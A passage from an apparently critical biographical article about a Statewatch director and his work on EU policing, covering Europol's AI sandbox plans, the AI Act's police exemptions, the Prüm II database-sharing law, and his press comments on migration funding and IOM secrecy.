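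Europol's plans were more concrete. It was developing a "sandbox", an isolated computer environment for building and testing software. In an April 2023 paper, it proposed two separate areas, both open only to its own staff:

1. The first would contain no personal data. Europol wanted a basic version of it quickly, so that work on new tools could begin.
2. In the second, staff would test promising tools on "a live, operational dataset containing personal data". Tools that passed the legal and security checks could then go into use.

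Isolation stops a faulty tool from disrupting police work during a test, but it does not settle whether Europol should use people's data for this purpose, or prevent a tool from learning the biases in police records. In January 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor met Europol officials, who promised information about their research projects and safeguards. None had arrived by October, so the supervisor wrote to ask for it. Jones and Lanneau did not find out how Europol replied.

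The supervisor had similar difficulties with AI that Europol wanted for its investigations. In 2021 it described Europol's explanation of a machine learning project as "often incomplete". Europol asked for advice on a new facial recognition system in October 2023, but had assessed the data protection risks of only one of the system's three intended purposes. These opinions are among the strongest evidence in the report because they come from a regulator that had access to Europol's assessments. They show that Europol prepared poorly, but not that the tools harmed anyone.

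### Responses and later developments

The police and the Act's negotiators had made their case before the report came out. In May 2022 the European Police Chiefs Convention called for specific exemptions for police. Officials often argue that police need AI to keep pace with criminals, and one Europol official wrote in *Police Chief* magazine that it can make policing "more efficient and effective". Jones and Lanneau replied that this may well be true, but that it is an open question whether the outcome is desirable.

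When negotiators reached a deal on the Act in December 2023, Carme Artigas, Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, called it "a historic achievement" and said it balanced innovation against full respect for fundamental rights. Statewatch argues that for police and migration authorities the text does "quite the opposite".

There is a reasonable case for some police secrecy. A suspect who learns that an AI system has flagged him might destroy evidence, and for reasons like this, data protection law already lets police delay telling people about the use of their data. The argument is weaker for the closed register, because a general description of a system need not reveal whom the police are investigating. It also doesn't explain why the ban on predicting crime from profiling has no equivalent for migration.

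Thomas Wahl, a senior researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, covered the report for the legal journal eucrim. Wahl (2025), in *Statewatch*, summarised its findings and its call for more scrutiny but did not test its claims.

A proposal for new legislation on Europol raised the issue of the agency's powers again in June 2026. Lanneau wrote Statewatch's article about the proposal that September.

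## Interviews, briefings and public talks

While he was director, Jones also shared his views with activists, journalists and online audiences. These remarks are short and mostly lack references, so they need checking against the laws and documents he discussed.

### The CIVICUS interview on Prüm II

Jones told CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, why he objected to Prüm II, a law that expands the network linking national police databases in the EU. The interview, *Interconnected police records facilitate cross-border access to information on protesters and activists*, has no date, but Jones described the law as passed and mentioned upcoming elections, so he probably gave it between late 2023 and the European elections of June 2024.

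He said the EU had passed the law in November 2023, but Parliament approved it on 8 February 2024 and the Council on 26 February, and it entered into force on 25 April, according to eucrim's *Prüm II Regulation Enters Into Force*. Negotiators probably reached their deal in November, since Parliament was voting on a text it had already agreed with the Council (European Parliament, 2024).

The network began as a 2005 treaty between a few countries. The Council had made it EU law by 2008, a process that Jones said bypassed parliamentary scrutiny. Those rules required countries to let each other search fingerprints, DNA profiles and vehicle registrations. Prüm II adds facial images and, for countries that choose to take part, police records. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/982* (2024), police in Porto with a fingerprint from a burglary would search for its owner like this:

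1. The Portuguese police record their reasons for the search, including the case and the offence, and submit the fingerprint to a central router managed by eu-LISA.
2. The router sends it to the police databases of all the other countries, or only selected ones, and to Europol.
3. Each database runs the search automatically. If a print in Austria matches, the router returns that print and a reference number, but no name.
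4. A qualified member of staff in Portugal compares the two prints and decides whether they really match.
5. If they do, the Portuguese police describe the facts and the offence to Austria and ask for the person's details.
6. Austrian officials decide whether to release a limited set of identifying data, normally within 48 hours. National law may require a judge's permission first. Any exchange beyond that falls under a separate EU law on police information.

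Facial image searches follow the same steps, but only for offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least a year. DNA searches are broader because a country compares every profile in its database with those in all the other databases when it first connects to the router, then does the same with each new profile.

The European Union says it made the law because countries without internal borders need to exchange police data quickly, and because the older rules had proved important against terrorism and cross-border crime. The router will also reduce the connections each country needs from at least 26 for each type of data to one for all its biometric data. National police often could not search the fingerprints and other biometric data that Europol holds from non-EU governments, some of it collected in war zones. The network can also help police find missing people and identify human remains.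 EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal, summarises the law's aim as closing information gaps.

### Protesters and police records

Jones said police often arrest peaceful protesters and open files on them, and that Prüm II would help police in other countries find those files. He mentioned restrictions on protests over Gaza, police interest in non-violent environmental groups, and the prosecution of people who help migrants. He expected the law to create "new avenues for monitoring people exercising their rights", at a time when more governments with little regard for civil liberties might come to power.

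He made two mistakes about the law, and both make the danger look greater. He said that searches of police records, unlike searches of faces, had no minimum level of offence, but the one-year threshold applies to both. Fingerprint and DNA searches are the ones without a threshold. He also defined police records as any type of information in national police registers, but the final law limits the shared index to basic details of suspects and convicted people: names, aliases, date and country of birth, nationality and gender. He may have been relying on an earlier draft.

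Suppose Dutch police arrest an environmental activist at a road blockade and list her as a suspect. If the Netherlands and Spain both join the index, Spanish police could later search for her while investigating an offence in Spain. The system would compare coded versions of her name and return a reference number showing that the Dutch police have a record, but not the record itself. This is much narrower than the ready access to "vast amounts" of data that Jones described.

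A weaker version of his argument still holds. The Spanish police would learn that the activist has a police record abroad, even if no court had convicted her, and they could then ask for more. The one-year threshold is also low, and it depends on the law of the country making the search, so a government could widen its access to other countries' indexes by raising its penalties for disruptive protest.

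### Safeguards and other objections

Jones acknowledged that the final text was better than the Commission's proposal. For example, countries must assess the data protection risks before they connect their databases, a requirement in the original Prüm rules that the Commission had left out. He credited European Digital Rights with the improvements. Statewatch had an interest in that claim because it had co-written the network's position paper on the proposal. Biometric Update covered the paper in *EDRi, Statewatch call for ban of EU-wide police facial recognition system*.

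The law also requires police to log their searches, forbids profiling in facial image searches and requires a person to decide whether to release identifying data. eucrim attributes the emphasis on human decisions to demands from the European Parliament. Jones doubted that anyone would enforce such rules properly, because the EU keeps giving data protection authorities new tasks without more staff or money. This objection is stronger than the one about thresholds, because search logs offer no protection if the authorities don't have time to inspect them.

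He was also concerned about errors in police files and about whom the police put in them. He said British police had illegally stored vast amounts of data on young Black men. He also said that Britain, which takes part in the existing network, would probably be invited to join the new one. The Home Office's *EM on EU legislation concerning the exchange of data for police cooperation* (2024) is the British government's account of the new law.

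Europol's new role worried Jones because the agency exchanges data with police forces that have little respect for basic rights. Under Prüm II, it can search national databases using biometric data from those forces, but governments decide whether to send Europol further information after a match, and Europol needs their consent to use what it finds.

Jones also objected to the link between the router and the Common Identity Repository, the shared store of identity data on non-EU nationals. Police may search both at once only if they have reasonable grounds to think the repository holds data on someone involved in, or a victim of, terrorism or another serious crime. He expected the EU to connect more databases through the same infrastructure. The law does not provide for this, but the EU has already expanded the network once.

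When CIVICUS asked how the EU should balance security with rights, Jones rejected the idea that one must come at the expense of the other. He said that education, work, healthcare and community support make people safer without new police powers. That may be true of crime in general, but these measures don't help an investigator identify someone from a fingerprint.

The scholarly article *Dancing in the Dark* supports a related complaint about how the EU made the law. It argues that the public consultation on Prüm II sidelined reasonable concerns and so reinforced the security agenda.

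### What changed since his 2012 article

Jones had covered the original network in *Complex, technologically fraught and expensive*, which Statewatch's journal published in June 2012. He mostly described a system that barely worked. The deadline for joining was August 2011, but by March 2012 only 13 of the 27 member states were exchanging DNA data, ten were exchanging fingerprints and ten were exchanging vehicle data. Because every country had to connect separately to every other, the full network needed 702 interfaces. Romania had not yet acquired the interface for its fingerprint system, and Ireland had no fully operational DNA database.

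He relied on the EU's own progress reports, including an evaluation by the Polish presidency of the Council, from which he took most of his title. The Commission also described automated searching as the most complex part of the rules to implement in a December 2012 report, listed in EU Monitor's *Implementation of the Council Decision on the stepping up of cross-border cooperation* (2012).

Both in 2012 and in the interview, Jones questioned whether the network was necessary, proportionate and accountable, and objected that EU rules were pushing countries to build new police databases. His example in 2012 was Ireland, where a government bill gave compliance with Prüm as one of its main purposes. His example in the interview was facial images, which Prüm II obliges countries to make available from their police databases. In practice, this means countries must have a database of them. Jones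 thought police might one day connect these databases to CCTV cameras, though he said there was no sign that anyone was doing so.

His objections about protesters' records, Europol's searches and the link to the Common Identity Repository were new, because the original network had none of these features. He no longer mentioned cost, delay or the risk of false matches. In his 2012 article, he had drawn on Topfer's *Network with errors*, an earlier Statewatch analysis of the pitfalls of exchanging DNA data, and warned that false matches would become more likely as more countries joined. That concern remains relevant now that countries will compare entire DNA databases, though Prüm II requires the Commission to set a minimum standard for DNA matches and staff to review any match before confirming it.

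Jones suggested in 2012 that governments might ask the EU's new IT agency, now known as eu-LISA, to help with the network. The agency is now responsible for building and managing the router. In 2026 the Council of the EU was still updating its record of how far countries had implemented the older rules, in the same series of documents that Jones had used in 2012.

### Comments to the press

Journalists usually quote Jones as a critic of EU migration and border policy. Their articles are evidence of his views and of journalists' interest in them, but not that he influenced any law.

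In May 2022, *Digital Fortress Europe #3*, an investigation by the Greek reporters' group MIIR for the European Data Journalism Network, quoted Jones on the companies that build eu-LISA's databases. Statewatch had found that private contractors received about €1.5 billion for eu-LISA's systems between 2014 and 2020. In 2020, the French companies Idemia and Sopra Steria won a contract worth €300 million.

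Jones told the reporters that governments and members of the European Parliament negotiate changes to the databases in long, very secret talks, and that "we don't know" what real influence the companies have. This is more cautious than his description of a "state-corporate merger" in *Market Forces*, and it fits the evidence better.

He also criticised the plan to exempt existing systems from the draft AI Act and said the EU had put money into databases to increase deportations. Some of his quotes in the article read as if translated into Greek and back, so the exact wording may not be his.

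Jones commented on the EU's 2028–2034 budget in July 2025. EUobserver appears to have been the first to report his remarks, in *Next EU budget seen as funding migration crackdown* on 16 July. The article concerned a paper by the Polish presidency of the Council, which Statewatch had leaked and covered in *EU states demand more migration control cash in next long-term budget*. In the paper, the presidency discussed new money for partnerships with non-EU countries and called for more human rights oversight of the funds.

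Jones replied that if the EU was intent on working with "militias and dictators", it was hard to see how it could uphold any human rights safeguards. He also predicted that the budget would "fund more death at Europe's borders". Five days later, InfoMigrants' *EU migration budget* (2025) reported that he had made the comment about safeguards at a briefing. It applied the comment to EU funding for countries such as Tunisia and Libya but left out the condition about militias and dictators, which made the comment sound like a general one.

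He was right to expect more money for migration control. The European Commission (2025) proposed tripling subsidies for three funds covering asylum and migration, borders and internal security. In June 2026 the Cypriot presidency of the Council suggested cutting the overall budget by 2% but keeping €30.6 billion for migration and border management, according to ECRE, an alliance of refugee organisations. Payments to governments such as Tunisia's would come from a separate instrument, Global Europe, so these figures don't show whether authoritarian regimes will receive more. Budget figures also can't test his prediction about deaths, which is a judgement about the policy's effects.

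In December 2025, shortly before he stepped down as director, Jones criticised the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN's migration agency. It had cited UN immunity when refusing to release documents about an EU-funded programme that helps migrants return from Greece to their home countries. IOM expected to assist 17,000 people in one phase of this work, with support including counselling, flight tickets and a cash grant.

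Jones called the agency's position a "structural absurdity" in The New Humanitarian's *IOM uses UN immunity to avoid scrutiny of Greek returns* (22 December 2025). He argued that international organisations now carry out sensitive state functions but escape the checks that apply to states. UN bodies have immunity so that governments can't use their own courts to put pressure on them. That is a good reason for immunity, but a weak one for keeping documents about publicly funded returns secret. Some of the same information may still be available from the Commission, which has to answer access-to-documents requests.

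### The webinar on AI and authoritarian politics

On 17 June 2025, Jones and Lanneau presented *Automating Authority* at Statewatch's public online event *Artificial intelligence, artificial security* (2025). Mizue Aizeki and Bárbara Paes of the Collaborative Research Center for Resilience joined them to discuss the technology behind the United States' efforts to extend its border controls abroad. Statewatch published a video and the slides. According to the speaker notes, Jones has an undergraduate degree in history and a master's in human rights, and has written for *The Guardian*, *The Intercept* and *Politico Europe*, among others.

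The invitation linked AI in European policing to Donald Trump's return to power and the treatment of migrants and supporters of Palestinian rights in the United States. It said the European technologies "will reinforce" racism, discrimination and violence, although many of the systems in the report were still plans or studies.

It also attributed the AI Act's exemptions "in large part" to lobbying by police forces and increasingly authoritarian governments, a stronger claim than Jones and Lanneau had made in the report.
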